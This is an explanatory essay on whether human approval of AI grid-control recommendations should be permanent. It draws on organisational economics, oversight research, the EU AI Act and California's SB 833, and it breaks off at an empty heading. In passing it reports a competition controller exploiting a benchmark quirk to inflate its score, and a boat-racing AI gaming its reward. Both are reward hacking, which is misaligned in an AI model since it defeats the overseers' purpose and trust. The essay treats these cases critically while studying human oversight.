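# When Human Final Authority over AI Recommendations Should Be Permanent by Design

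## How a grid control room works and where AI advice enters

Final authority over an AI recommendation is the right to accept or refuse an action an AI system proposes, with no further appeal during operation. Organisations that bring AI into safety-critical work often give this right to a person, but whether the person should keep it once the AI has become very good is a separate question. Electricity grids are a good place to study that question because their control rooms have combined human judgement with automatic control for decades, and a wrong action can black out a region.

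Suppose a power line fails on a hot afternoon, and its power shifts to a neighbouring line, loading it to 108% of its limit. An AI tool proposes changing the connections inside one substation, which in simulation brings the neighbouring line down to 94%. The control-room operator, the person on shift who monitors the grid and orders or approves changes to it, has perhaps ten minutes to accept the proposal, refuse it or find something better. The operator accepts. Over the next year, operators accept two hundred more such proposals, and none turns out badly. The transmission system operator (TSO), the organisation that runs the grid, must now decide whether the approval step was a trial period, which the AI has passed, or a requirement to keep however long the good record grows.

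### What operators do and what they see

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the operator's job from inside RTE, the French transmission system operator. Operators keep the flow on every line within its limits while maintenance crews take equipment out of service and the weather changes wind and solar output. They can reroute power by switching, which means connecting or disconnecting lines or regrouping them inside a substation. They can also redispatch, which means telling some power stations to produce more and others less. Their other options are to use batteries or limit consumption by a few percent. Switching costs little and redispatch is expensive, so a tool that finds good switching actions can save money.

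Finding them is mostly manual work. An operator picks a candidate from experience, runs it in a simulator and looks at the result. Learning an unfamiliar part of the grid this way can take months. The search is harder because alternating current spreads over all available paths and can't be steered with a valve, so relieving one line loads others.

Operators see the grid through the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that collects measurements, raises alarms and calculates the grid's state. Its alarm processor compares incoming readings and switch positions with their limits or expected values, and puts a message on the screen when one of them is out of line. Its state estimator deals with the fact that readings are noisy and some are missing. If *z*ᵢ is a reading, *h*ᵢ(*x*) the value that a model of the network predicts for that reading when the grid is in state *x*,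 and σᵢ the meter's typical error, the estimator looks for the state that minimises

Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / σᵢ²

From that state the EMS can work out the flow on every line, including lines whose meters have failed.

The estimate then feeds a test that governs much of an operator's day. The US energy regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), explains the rule in its *Reliability Primer* (2024): the grid must at all times be able to lose its most important generator or line and still stay within its emergency limits. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion. To check it, the EMS removes components one at a time in calculation and looks at what would happen to the rest. For a line ℓ and a lost line *e*, the standard approximation is

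flow on ℓ afterwards = flow on ℓ now + *L* × flow on *e* now

where *L* is the share of *e*'s flow that would move to ℓ. Say that line A carries 300 megawatts, line B carries 400 with an emergency limit of 500, and 60% of A's flow would shift to B. Losing A would put B at 580. Nothing is overloaded yet, but the grid is already in breach and the operator has to act. A good deal of what an AI tool might recommend is of this kind, a remedy for something that has not happened.

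Control-room displays have not kept up with operators' work. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) traces typical control-centre software back to requirements from the late 1960s. It also reports that each upgrade of protection equipment tends to send more alarms to the control room, until superfluous messages overwhelm operators. The 2020 paper describes dozens of screens that give few indications of how to respond to the information they display.

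### How long each action can wait

Grid actions differ enormously in the time they leave for thought.

| Time available | Typical actions | What decides at the moment of action |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays detect a short circuit and open a circuit breaker | Settings that engineers chose beforehand |
| Seconds | Automatic frequency control adjusts generators; automatic load shedding cuts off customers | Control software and thresholds that people chose beforehand |
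| Minutes | Switching and redispatch | The operator |
| Hours | Restoration after a blackout | Operators, together with power stations and neighbouring TSOs |
| Days or longer | Planning of maintenance outages and of the next day's operation | Planning staff and operators |

A relay senses an abnormal current or voltage and disconnects the line before anyone could read a message about it. As FERC explains, relays often reconnect the line automatically after a preset delay, on the assumption that the cause, such as lightning or a branch, has gone. If the fault is still there, the relay disconnects the line again and leaves it off until a maintenance crew deals with it.

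The next level of control responds to the grid's frequency, which reflects the balance between production and consumption and falls when a large generator drops out. Automatic generation control then raises the output of other plants. If the frequency falls too far, relays begin load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. This decision harms the customers who lose power, but it happens too quickly for a person to approve it.

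People exercise their authority over protective relays in advance, by deciding how the relays must be set. FERC's *Order No. 733* (2010) approved a standard that requires the owners of certain relays to set them to specific criteria, so that the relays detect every fault without interfering with operators' ability to protect the grid. Engineers debate the rule, test it and answer for it, but nobody approves each trip. Relays have acted without that approval for decades, so what remains in dispute is whether a person must approve the slower decisions in grid control.

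Operators have minutes for switching and redispatch largely because lines heat up gradually. Some lines have emergency ratings that allow a higher load for two or four hours. But operators may have to decide before damage is close, because generators take time to start. A gas turbine may start within minutes, but a steam plant may need several hours, so an operator who wants the steam plant must order it to start long before the overload.

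Operators used to dispatch generators and reconnect every line by hand. Marot and colleagues describe how automatic generation control, automatic reclosing and special protection schemes took over much of this work. They expect operators to become planners who step in when automation is missing or fails, and compare them to airline pilots, who now plan a trajectory and leave most of the steering to an autopilot.

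### The 2023 assistant and what followed

A tool like the one in the hot-afternoon case has existed as a prototype since 2023. The Viennese company enliteAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator), using a modified version of AlphaZero, the program known for mastering chess and Go. Paired with a redispatch optimiser, the agent won the 2022 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition started by RTE, in which it acted without a human operator. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues then rebuilt it as an adviser in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023).

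The assistant monitors the grid and, when it predicts an overload, searches for remedies and gives the operator a ranked list of actions. The operator tests candidates in a simulation, which includes a check of the N-1 criterion, and an action takes effect only after the operator confirms it. The list is ready in under three seconds, and the time available for a remedy ranges from a few minutes to several hours, so nearly all of it is left for human judgement. The designers kept the final decision with the operator "to preserve human control and accountability", although the agent had no technical need for an approver.

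On a simulated grid with 118 substations, the agent and optimiser together kept the grid running in 82% of scenarios, against 75% for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60%. Fuxjäger and colleagues then took plans that used only switching and replayed them with the wind forecast wrong, for instance with 25% too much wind in the east and 25% too little in the west. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced the overload, but a small share made it far worse than doing nothing would have, in some cases disastrously. The operator would therefore have to pick out the few dangerous proposals among many good ones, in minutes. The prototype did not yet include a tool for testing proposals against forecast errors, and its makers wrote that there was "still a long way to a real control room".

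Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues entered the 2026 edition of the simulated competition with a controller that has no learned decision rule (*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, 2026). It generates candidate actions by optimisation, simulates each of them ten minutes ahead and chooses the best. It completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios, and no person approved any of its decisions. It made 99% of them in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

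Part of that score comes from a quirk of the benchmark. The simulated attacker gives up on a region if one of the region's vulnerable lines is already out of service, and the controller exploits this by keeping such lines disconnected. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues turned this trick off in their own 764 test runs, successful attacks rose from 62 to 2,378 and completed runs fell from 706 to 679. The controller would still be good without the trick. But as they point out, a real adversary would not follow such a rule and might well exploit the spare capacity that the controller had given up.

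Results on real grid data are more modest. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes a switching optimiser that its developers tested with the German TSOs on 71 past days, hour by hour. It reduced simulated redispatch by about 7%. This is not directly comparable with the 60% figure from 2023, because the German test measured volume rather than cost and allowed at most five line openings and no regrouping inside substations. Still, the 2023 team had expected savings to shrink outside the simulator. The median calculation took 34 minutes of computing time, which suits planning better than an emergency. The optimiser's objective did not account for the effort of carrying out an action, such as coordinating with power plant staff, and operators who reviewed the results said some of the proposed actions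 might not be worth it.

Researchers have done similar work with data from TenneT, the Dutch TSO, whose GridOptions tool also offers operators a choice of switching plans. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) computes next-day plans and treats the problem as a trade-off, since a plan that lowers the worst line loading may need more switching or keep the grid away from its normal layout for longer. Software can find the best plans for each balance of these aims, but someone still has to choose the balance.

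### What control rooms use in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in the control room. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, lists working tools that predict how full the grid's batteries will be and how much power large flexible customers will draw. A tool that looks for errors behind odd market prices was still in development. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports that the two US power companies attribute savings of $20 million to AI in dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour to AI in forecasting. A bad forecast can mislead an operator, but it doesn't include a recommended action, so the question of final authority hardly arises.

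One place AI advice enters is outage planning. The California Independent System Operator, which also oversees reliability across much of the western US, receives more than 700 requests a day to take generators or lines out of service, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the operator's AI system, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a group of AI agents now checks more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* had described the earlier pilot as a first for a US grid operator. The reviewers keep final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation, but Khuhro doesn't report how often they overrule the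 system, so it is hard to know how much they still decide themselves.

Alarm sorting is at the demonstration stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body that many utilities fund, has a public test version of aLLarMa, a language-model tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms and helps to rank them. The 2026 update added "basic suggested actions", according to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). With this small addition to the software, a tool for reading alarms has begun to recommend actions. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, also has an alarm tool. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents it alongside eGridGPT, a research system that combines language models with a simulated copy of the grid to advise operators.

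The use of AI to advise operators during live emergencies is still mostly at the planning stage. ERCOT's list of potential uses for language models includes recommending actions such as load shedding. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US government's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support operators in real time. Poor record-keeping is one obstacle to such uses. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. A TSO that could not do this would struggle to tell whether two hundred accepted proposals had been good ones.

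The industry disagrees about whether the approval step will stay. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, has an AI tool that checks applications to connect new power plants. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, rules out talk of autonomous operation and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever". A post on the industry forum Energy Central predicts that utilities will hand routine and time-critical tasks to AI in phases as they gain confidence. The 2020 paper from RTE says that responsibility for a critical system must stay with its operators. Two years later Marot and colleagues, a team with the same lead author, wrote that a TSO might omit the operator's confirmation where the response has to be fast, or where an automated process keeps producing the expected outcome. Relays have long acted without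 case-by-case approval because they have to be fast. Two hundred good switching proposals in a row would largely meet the second condition.

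## What final authority is and what makes it permanent

An operator who has accepted two hundred switching proposals may have judged every one, or may have stopped reading them at some point. A TSO's rulebook describes both cases in the same words, as the tool proposing and the person deciding. Before the TSO decides whether to make the approval step permanent, it has to know what the step gives the operator and what making it permanent would commit the TSO to.

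### Approving, interrupting, setting limits and reviewing

When a person with final authority refuses a proposed action, no supervisor or software can override the refusal. A court or an inquiry may still condemn it later.

Final authority is easy to confuse with other powers over automation. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sorts the ways of combining people and AI in critical infrastructure into four oversight modes.

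| Mode | What the person does | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation; engineers set constraints and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping a cascade of failures | The system acts |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Predictive maintenance, steady operation | The system acts |
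| Human in the loop | Approves each high-impact action before it takes effect | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network | The proposal lapses |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | The system acts within the existing limits |

For Sharma and Pursiainen the crucial line runs between a human on the loop, who can override, and a human in the loop, whose approval is part of the decision. The last column of the table gives a quick way to find that line in a real control room. Suppose a vendor adds a countdown, so that a proposal executes after sixty seconds unless the operator objects. The screen looks almost the same as before, but the operator now has only a power to interrupt. (Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If nobody answers the proposal on the hot afternoon, the line stays at 108% of its limit.)

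A human in command decides on rules rather than individual cases. Sharma and Pursiainen assign this mode to large failures and cyberattacks, where the trade-offs call for political and legal accountability, but they also expect several modes to operate at the same time. For example, a TSO's managers could decide which substations a switching tool may touch, while an operator approves each action at those substations.

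Review happens after an AI system has acted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people who watch a system's outputs in real time from developers, who study its performance over longer periods and can retrain it, and from compliance staff, who enforce rules and contracts. Developers who find a fault through this kind of review can prevent many later bad actions, but they can't undo the one that has already happened. An operator can often close a wrongly opened power line within minutes, but if a city has already spent an evening without power, nobody can reverse that.

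### Why a less informed superior says yes

A right to decide doesn't guarantee control over what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right "formal authority" and the effective control "real authority", and they use a small mathematical model to explain why someone can have the first without the second. Shareholders, for example, often have little control over their board, and executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

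A superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or do nothing, which is worth zero. At the start all the projects look alike, and at least one would do serious harm. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. Both make an effort to learn what every project is worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

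Suppose the superior has formal authority. If she has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite and gets *B*, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate knows, she receives a proposal that she can't judge. She could refuse it and get zero. She could pick another project blindly and risk the harmful one. Or she could accept and get α*B* on average, which is more than zero, so she accepts. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

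*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − the cost of her effort

She can veto any proposal throughout. Yet in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases the subordinate settles the outcome.

The same formula shows how hard she will try to inform herself. Raising *E* slightly gains her (1 − α*e*)*B* per unit, and she stops when that gain no longer justifies the extra effort. The gain is 75% of *B* if α and *e* are both 0.5, 19% if both are 0.9, and 2% if both are 0.99. As the subordinate becomes better informed and more trustworthy, the superior gains less from checking, so a sensible superior checks less.

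Time pressure has the same effect. In a variant of the model, the superior investigates after the proposal arrives, and delay reduces the project's value. The superior then checks less thoroughly when the deadline is shorter, and doesn't check at all when α is high enough. A superior with many subordinates also knows less about each one's work.

The operators in this model are neither lazy nor gullible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, would be an additional problem. Training operators to be more sceptical may therefore not be enough, because an operator with no bias could still have good reason to click OK.

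Aghion and Tirole also compare approval beforehand with a right to stop a project once it is running. Stopping a running project causes a loss, so the superior steps in only when the mistake would cause a larger one. If stopping causes a loss of 10, she allows every mistake that would cause a loss of less than 10. A TSO that moves its operators from approving actions to overriding them should expect the same pattern. The operators would still have reason to stop disasters, but they would let many small errors through.

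### Where an AI adviser differs from a subordinate

An operator with an AI adviser is under more pressure to approve a proposal than a superior with a subordinate. The superior who refuses gets zero, while the operator who refuses on the hot afternoon still has an overloaded line and less time to deal with it. To be approved, a proposal only has to look better than waiting or than an untested idea of the operator's own.

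The comparison is weaker in other respects. The subordinate has private interests, such as a career or an easier workload, while software has an objective that its developers wrote. Its α falls below 1 when they leave something out, as with the German switching optimiser, whose objective omitted the effort of coordinating with power plant staff. Developers can narrow such gaps, but an operator still has to infer α from a track record, whereas the superior in the model knows it. A record from ordinary days may be a poor guide to an unusual one.

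The model's subordinate also admits when he knows nothing, because a blind recommendation could hurt him too. A bad recommendation can't hurt software, so software lacks that reason to admit ignorance. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. One is that automated systems will transfer control to people in unusual situations. Many systems can't reliably identify the limits of their own abilities, and some detect high uncertainty but have no mechanism for handing over control.

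Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior who often overrules her subordinate discourages him from finding things out. They conclude that a firm does best when its superiors have slightly too much to do, because busy superiors leave people room for initiative. This argument doesn't apply to a switching tool, which searches just as thoroughly after an operator rejects its recommendation, but the operator's own effort may fade. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, studies that problem with a model in which an organisation can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices match the organisation's interests more closely, but the organisation also has to motivate the person to learn about the options. When it wants that learning, it is more likely to give the person the decision, and it may even invest less in the AI's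 reliability. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the underlying worry as people falling asleep at the wheel. For a grid, leaving real decisions with operators is easier to defend than making the tool worse to keep them alert, since the errors it let through could black out a region.

Finally, the TSO, rather than the operator, owns the outcome, and it can reward or punish the operator's choices. According to the EDPS, people who oversee automated systems may avoid overriding a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. This lopsided blame, which the model leaves out, gives the operator one more reason to accept a recommendation.

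### A five-part test of real authority

The model's superior says yes because she lacks information, time or anything better to do. Real organisations add further obstacles. An operator has real authority over a class of AI recommendations only with all of the following:

1. accurate information that does not come only from the adviser
2. enough time to use it
3. the competence to judge the proposal
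4. a workable alternative to accepting
5. the power and the freedom to refuse

The independence of the information matters because *E* in the model is what the superior finds out for herself. An operator who studies the adviser's own simulation for ten minutes may learn nothing about an error in the wind forecast behind it. Readings from the energy management system or a call to a neighbouring TSO could reveal the error. An explanation that the adviser generates is not independent either. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which simple explanations of wrong recommendations were associated with worse treatment choices. The overseer also has to notice and understand the information. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether a sign of trouble is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. A correct measurement on the fortieth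 screen, for example, is available but easily missed.

Full independence may be unrealistic when the adviser searches thousands of options. Aghion and Tirole describe a partial substitute in a footnote. If one possible project would harm the superior, and the subordinate can give her verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. This lets her block the worst project, though she still can't pick the best one. A TSO could likewise require every proposal to come with a check that the operator's own software can repeat. The operator would then have real authority over whether to run a dangerous action, while the adviser would in effect choose among the safe ones.

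The time that counts runs from when the operator notices the problem to the last moment an alternative would still work. A tool that answers in three seconds helps, but not if the operator's only alternative is a power station that takes hours to start.

It is hard for people to stay competent when they work with a good adviser. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that an organisation installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the operator could judge the computer's decisions only at a general level, as acceptable or not.

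*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unattractive options from pseudo-options. Halting a whole production line is an unattractive but real option, while a stop button that doesn't work is a pseudo-option. Under this distinction, an expensive redispatch that is ready to go counts as a workable alternative, but a refusal that leaves the operator with no remedy hardly does. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had such a choice. This is evidence about how participants felt rather than how much control they had, but an operator who feels like a bystander may well stop looking for alternatives.

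The last part of the test covers both the software and the workplace. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the right to change the classification but little freedom to use it. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

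Sterz and colleagues reach similar conditions from a different starting point, which is that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They call an overseer effective if that person has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control and fitting intentions. The table lists the five parts with their conditions and some of the mistaken assumptions that the EDPS identifies.

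| Part of the test | Closest condition in Sterz and colleagues | Mistaken assumptions on the EDPS list |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, accurate information | Epistemic access | Automation does not influence human judgement; explanations improve oversight |
| Enough time | Epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power | People are able to do the task |
| Competence | None; it supports the other conditions | People know what to do |
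| A workable alternative | Causal power | Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings |
| Power and freedom to refuse | Causal power and self-control | People have the authority to decide; people have suitable means of overriding |

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it largely consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their other conditions already cover. It still makes sense for a TSO to list competence separately because a lack of it needs a different remedy. Better screens won't help an operator who has forgotten how to redispatch by hand. Self-control also matters, for a reason the five parts could miss. A skilled operator who is at the end of a night shift, or so bored that attention drifts, may be unable to use that skill. The test therefore has to cover competence during the shift in question rather than on the day of the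 exam.

The test for final authority doesn't require fitting intentions. An operator who refuses good proposals out of spite still has real authority, but uses it badly. The EDPS lists good intentions among the things organisations wrongly take for granted. Its example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which staff passed automated debt notices without proper review because managers rewarded volume. It says organisations also wrongly take for granted that systems will operate in the conditions their designers expected, that a supervised decision isn't an automated one, and that people and machines together do better than either alone. The EDPS's cases, most of which concern welfare, policing and medicine, show that an organisation can write a right to override into its procedures and lose it in practice. They are illustrations and don't measure how often oversight fails.

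### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a related, better-known phrase. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons, and write that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give it a philosophical basis with two necessary conditions.

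Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. They illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to be able to understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

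Neither condition requires a person to be involved at the moment of action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that someone must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and they also deny that having a person in the loop is enough for meaningful human control. Their account covers the whole arrangement, from designers to users, whereas the five-part test covers one person facing one class of proposals. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody has final authority over its individual actions. An operator can also pass all five parts of the test while using an adviser that follows the wrong features, as the wolf program did, in which case the operator's refusals have to make up for the bad design.

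Their account exposes a danger that the five parts don't cover. Developers may know a tool's limits but assume that its users will answer for what it does, while the users may accept that responsibility but overestimate the tool. Then no one has both the understanding and the acceptance of responsibility that the tracing condition requires. This could easily happen when a TSO buys its adviser from a vendor.

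### What people keep, and what secures it

"People must always have the last word" can mean three things. People may keep approval of each action. They may keep a class of decisions, such as load shedding, and leave the rest to software; a class they keep permanently is a reserved decision. Or they may keep only the power to stop, replace or redirect the system. Companies work in this last way. As Aghion and Tirole note, directors have wide powers to run a company, while shareholders retain formal authority over a few matters such as mergers, changes to the corporate charter and the election of directors. Two engineers could agree that a TSO must always be able to shut down its AI and still disagree about whether an operator should approve each switching action.

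Something has to secure whatever authority people keep. A physical switch can cut the connection between the adviser and the circuit breakers. Software can refuse to execute a command that lacks an operator's confirmation. Staffing can ensure that a trained person is on shift and has time to think. A law can forbid the TSO to remove any of these safeguards. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is one example of a legal requirement. Sharma and Pursiainen also mention technical guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI. Those functions would still work if the AI's software failed.

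Hardware, software and legal safeguards can all preserve a person's right to refuse, but they can't keep that person competent and unhurried. If a TSO cuts its night shift from two operators to one, the approval step and its rules stay in force, but the remaining operator may no longer have time to judge the proposals. Real authority can gradually be lost this way without anyone deciding to reduce it, whereas formal authority usually changes by decision.

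Human final authority is permanent by design when people keep it regardless of the AI's record, and only a deliberate decision made outside daily operation can remove it. Under earned autonomy, by contrast, authority passes to the AI in steps as its record meets stated thresholds, so the approval step might end automatically after the two hundredth good proposal. Under permanent authority, a good record may still lead a regulator to reconsider, but the approval step stays until the regulator has done so. One way to check is to find the most junior person who could remove the step and ask whether they could do it during a shift. Authority isn't permanent if a supervisor can tick a box marked "accept automatically" on a busy night, or a vendor can change the default in an update, even if the manual describes it as permanent.

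A rule can be permanent in this sense and still be changeable. A rule that nobody could alter would take a decision away from future operators and legislators, which seems inconsistent with wanting people to stay in charge.

### Three hard cases

An operator who always clicks OK has final authority, because no action takes effect without the click, and a law could make that authority permanent. The clicks don't show whether the authority is also real. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, and it treats the figure as a reason to ask questions. An expert who checks an excellent adviser's proposals would also accept nearly every one. The operator and the expert would act differently only when a proposal is wrong, so a year of two hundred good proposals can't distinguish them. Aghion and Tirole see the same difficulty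 in firms, where counting how often superiors overrule subordinates understates the superiors' influence if subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person without causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome. So a TSO that gives an operator four seconds per proposal can't fairly blame the operator for clicking "approve" when something goes wrong.

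A protective relay is almost the opposite case. Nobody has final authority over its individual trips, but the engineers who chose its settings had months to think, measurements to study and other settings to compare, and they could have refused a bad proposal. They may pass all five parts of the test for the settings, and the relay can meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. In Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme, the human is out of the loop at the moment of the trip and in command beforehand. The case carries over to AI only in part, because a relay's settings largely determine what it will do, so whoever approves the settings has more or less approved the trips. The limits on a learned switching tool leave it thousands of possible actions, and someone who approves the limits may have no idea which it will choose.

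The third case is a control room where AI switches lines by itself and a red button returns control to the operator. The law requires the button, and pressing it would stop the AI, so it isn't a pseudo-option in Sterz and colleagues' sense. But nobody has pressed it in ten years, even in an exercise. Somebody would then have to run the grid by hand, with skills that nobody on shift has used for years, so the operator's power to stop the AI is permanent but so far only formal. The EDPS describes a similar weakness in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots hesitated or struggled to override an automatic system that they had had little training on; two of the aircraft crashed.

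## What current rules and proposals make permanent

The law mostly leaves open whether a TSO with two hundred good proposals on record must keep the approval step. Neither the EU's AI Act nor North America's binding grid standards require an operator to approve each action that an AI tool proposes. A California bill would have required state agencies to have a person approve such actions, but legislators weakened the requirement and then let the bill lapse. International guidelines and AI companies' own statements tend to allow the approval step to end as a system proves reliable, while people keep the power to stop the system.

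### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. According to the recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the Act, such a component directly protects the infrastructure, or people and their property, but the infrastructure can function without it. A tool that monitors transformers for signs of fire seems to fit this description, and a forecast of tomorrow's wind probably doesn't. The adviser from the hot afternoon is harder to classify. It protects a line from overload, but a TSO may have bought it mainly to save money on redispatch, so its classification depends largely on the purpose for which the vendor sells it.

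The vendor of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

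Judged by the five-part test of real authority, Article 14 is strong on the power to refuse and on understanding the adviser, but it does not address how long the overseer has to decide or whether there is still a workable alternative to accepting. It also requires that the system can halt "in a safe state", but a stop button is less reassuring on a grid than on a factory floor. A tool that has been switching lines by itself may shut down cleanly and still leave the grid in a layout that nobody on shift chose or fully understands.

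Article 14 does not ban full automation. It requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification, where an organisation may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The EU's legislators could have required approval before action for electricity too, but chose not to. A TSO could probably comply by letting a tool switch lines while an operator watches and can override it, which is Sharma and Pursiainen's "human on the loop".

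The duties in Article 14 do not expire, and a good record does not exempt a tool from them. People must still be able to stop a tool that has run for ten years without a fault. The Act thus makes the power to intervene permanent but leaves the approval step to the TSO.

None of this applies to grids yet. The duties for listed high-risk uses, including electricity, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing the wording of Article 14.

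### California's SB 833

California state senator Jerry McNerney tried to make human approval of AI plans and actions a legal requirement. His Senate Bill 833 began in February 2025 as a one-sentence statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. The March version (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 833*, 2025) required any state agency in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor its AI in real time and "review and approve any plan or action" before execution. It set no threshold at which the approval requirement would lapse. The only exception was for an existing automated system that was critical to state infrastructure, if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised it, which is roughly the case for a protective relay.

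McNerney's argument for the bill didn't depend on how well AI performs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes the senator's view that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans". The committee also worried about faulty objectives, giving the example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a harbour, ramming other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning the race. Human approval might catch a switching tool doing something similar. But developers might one day fix this fault, so the committee's argument supports requiring approval only until they do.

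The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 3 June 2025. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it as "putting a human in the loop" in *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. That description was no longer quite accurate six weeks later, because the bill's last text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), replaced the narrow exception with a broad one. If an agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation" of the AI system, the agency would have had to review the system's actions periodically instead. A person would still have had to monitor the system in real time.

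The bill did not define "substantially disruptive". It let the agency drop approval without outside agreement and without first showing that the AI was reliable, although the agency had to assess the system's performance and safety once a year. Unlike earned autonomy, this exception would only have required the AI to be fast or busy, since having to approve hundreds of proposals an hour is disruptive whether the proposals are good or bad.

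The softened approval rule seems to have met little resistance. Industry opponents led by the trade group TechNet had objected mainly to a separate duty to report AI accidents, which McNerney agreed to remove. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records that the Assembly committee then approved the bill 15 to 0. The bill went next to the Appropriations Committee, which postponed a hearing in August 2025 and held the bill back on 13 August 2026. The two-year session has since ended, and bills do not carry over into the next one. The bill covered only state agencies, so even if it had passed, it would probably not have applied to the state's main grid control room, which is run by a nonprofit corporation, the California Independent System Operator.

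### North American grid rules

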